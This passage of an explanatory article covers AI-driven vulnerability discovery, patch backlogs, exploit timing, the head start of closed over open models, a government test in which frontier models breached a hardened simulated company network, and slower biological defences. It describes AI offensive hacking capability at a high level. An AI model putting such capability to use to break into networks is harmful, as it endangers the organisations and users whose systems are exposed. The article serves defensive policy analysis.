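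That percentage somewhat exaggerates the danger, because people had not checked most of the findings and some would turn out to be harmless. Among the flaws that both Anthropic's model and the maintainers rated, the model rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but he used Anthropic's records. He also found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, so a slow report can waste the effort of finding a flaw.

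Large companies seem to have coped better. Mosk found that the Glasswing firms did not become noticeably slower at fixing flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' discoveries to software makers. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The groups that package Linux for users also released fixes as quickly as before, typically within a day of disclosure.

But a company can seem to handle flaws quickly if analysts see only the ones it has finished with. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while the thirteen firms in Mosk's study together published about 470 extra flaws a month. Although the figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers about 50 partners, the partners probably had a large backlog of unpublished flaws.

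AI can shorten that queue by writing patches. OpenAI's system wrote one for every exploited Linux flaw, but security researchers review each patch before it goes to the maintainers. After ten days, 61 of the 948 flaws had a patch in the main version of the kernel, 43 had one in preparation, and 299 were under discussion. Some of that work may have started without OpenAI, because only 588 of the flaws were previously unknown, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. OpenAI supplied those figures, and outsiders have verified little of its work.

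On 8 November Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, wrote that fixes were arriving faster than new reports of flaws, which "sounds lovely if true", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. If so, the backlog of known flaws had begun to shrink, though many flaws could remain undiscovered.

None of these figures measure how quickly users have installed patches since Glasswing. Mosk did not observe whether users installed the patches, and the evidence on slower repairs in 2025 predates Glasswing. A model can write a patch in minutes, but somebody still has to test and install it. Finding flaws faster could slow this work by giving the same staff more patches to install.

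### How AI speeds up attacks

Every published patch also reveals to attackers where a flaw was. With AI, they can quickly and cheaply turn that information into a working exploit, as the $20 Chrome exploit built with GLM-5.3-Flash showed.

More patches can therefore make a computer less safe if its owner doesn't install them. Suppose attackers can learn of ten usable flaws a year in a product, and AI-assisted searches raise that to 22. Installing every update promptly protects an owner from most of them. Without updates, the computer has 22 publicly known flaws after a year instead of ten, and a cheap model can help attackers use any of them.

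The evidence on whether attackers are taking advantage of this is mixed. Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with large firms outside China. He found that public exploit code for the Glasswing firms' products rose roughly in proportion to disclosures, but the number of flaws used in real attacks did not rise. According to ITPro, Google's threat researchers reported in October that monthly disclosures across the industry had more than doubled since the start of the year, and that the number of exploited flaws had risen similarly.

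Both results could be right, because Google's figures cover far more companies and attackers may have concentrated on those with fewer resources. Mosk's estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase. The flat count at thirteen of the world's best-equipped firms is weak evidence that everyone else is keeping up.

### Whether four to seven months is enough

Defenders could use the four-to-seven-month lag to fix flaws before open models can find them. The table applies the earlier half-lives to a flaw that a closed model finds on its first day. In the first two columns of results a patch is available immediately, and in the last two it takes 90 days, the customary limit for keeping a reported flaw private.

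| Vulnerable systems | Left after 4 months, immediate patch | Left after 7 months, immediate patch | Left after 4 months, patch takes 90 days | Left after 7 months, patch takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft systems, constant 36-day half-life | 10% | 2% | 54% | 9% |
| Microsoft systems, if owners never patch 15% | 19% | 15% | 53% | 19% |
| Network devices, 369-day half-life | 80% | 67% | 94% | 79% |

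On Microsoft systems, the lag before open models catch up is long enough to protect most owners if the patch is ready early. Much of that protection is lost if writing and publishing the patch takes three months. Most network devices remain vulnerable in every case. Delaying an open release by another three months would help, but getting owners to update their routers within weeks would help far more.

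These percentages cover only flaws that defenders found. All systems remain vulnerable to flaws that the closed model missed or that nobody used it to look for. Early access also left out the makers of some of the equipment that attackers use most. In Mosk's data, the exploited flaws in Chinese products were mostly in routers and cameras, which attackers combine into large networks of infected devices. The makers of these Chinese products could not use Mythos Preview, but Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, which also make network equipment, could.

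No open model has clearly matched Mythos Preview across the full range of hacking skills. GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in July. GLM-5.3 almost closed that gap in August, but on Epoch AI's broader index it only matched closed models older than Mythos Preview. DeepSeek's November result against an OpenAI model comes from a single test, so it does not settle the comparison.

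For writing exploits, defenders' head start over open models lasted less than five months. Around the time it ended, Anthropic could count at most 421 fixes for more than 26,000 findings in open-source software. Big companies published thousands of repairs during the head start, but it was far too short to clear the open-source backlog.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models with hacking skills comparable to Astra's during 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Astra began reaching customers in September 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, they would arrive between January and April 2027.

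### A test against a hardened network

Defenders who cannot remove every flaw can try to make each one less useful by dividing a network into separate parts, limiting what each account may do, and watching for suspicious behaviour. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network much better protected than The Last Ones, to test whether such measures would stop the newest models.

The network had separate systems for ordinary staff, administrators and researchers. Its internal traffic was encrypted or signed, and each computer ran software that blocks suspicious programs. AISI did not deliberately build in a route for attackers. The models started without login credentials and had to gain control of the research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported in December that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6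 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took about 15 hours and cost $168, compared with almost 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Security that had stopped one generation of models therefore failed against the next, which soon became cheaper to use.

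The result fits OpenAI's own assessment that Astra had reached the "Critical" level under the company's safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model reaches this level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

But the test was easier than a real attack. A setup mistake gave the models access to internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach. The models did not have to break in from outside, and AISI had switched off their safeguards. One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.

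Help Net Security notes that the test also had no security team or AI system to respond to an intrusion, only automated protection. A team that noticed the attack during those 15 hours could have disconnected machines or changed passwords. The test therefore provides little evidence about defences that depend on a quick response, and stronger evidence that a company should not rely on good configuration alone.

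Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the simulation might be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help. He also warned against treating the test as proof that the models could reliably breach any well-protected organisation.

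The NCSC's advice includes fixing flaws within hours, watching systems continuously, and taking equipment offline if owners cannot patch or monitor it. Unplugging an unsupported router protects it from flaws that no model has found yet, which a patch cannot do. None of this requires new technology, as Haigh acknowledged, but organisations would have to work much faster than the measured half-lives suggest they do.

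### Biological defences take longer

A software maker can copy a finished patch to millions of computers at almost no cost, but a vaccine manufacturer has to produce every dose, and health workers have to administer each one. Researchers also need to test whether a vaccine is safe and effective, and AI cannot make trial participants develop immunity faster.

The COVID-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally quickly. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccines that December, after large trials. Those eleven months are longer than the lag between closed and open models, and they do not include the time needed to vaccinate most of the world. Work on the vaccines also began only once scientists knew which virus they were fighting. If a closed model shows that AI could help someone make a new virus, vaccine developers may have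 months of warning but no specific virus to design a vaccine against.

Governments can use that time to work on more general defences, such as factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine and networks that test wastewater for unfamiliar viruses. These take years to build because they need equipment, trained staff and steady funding, and they must keep running through long periods without an outbreak.

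Screening DNA orders is the biological defence most like a software patch. A supplier that already screens orders can quickly add a newly recognised danger to its list. Extending screening to every supplier is much slower, because it depends on governments. Delaying an open model's release by four to seven months could give suppliers time to improve their lists, but it would probably not be long enough to get the remaining suppliers to start screening.
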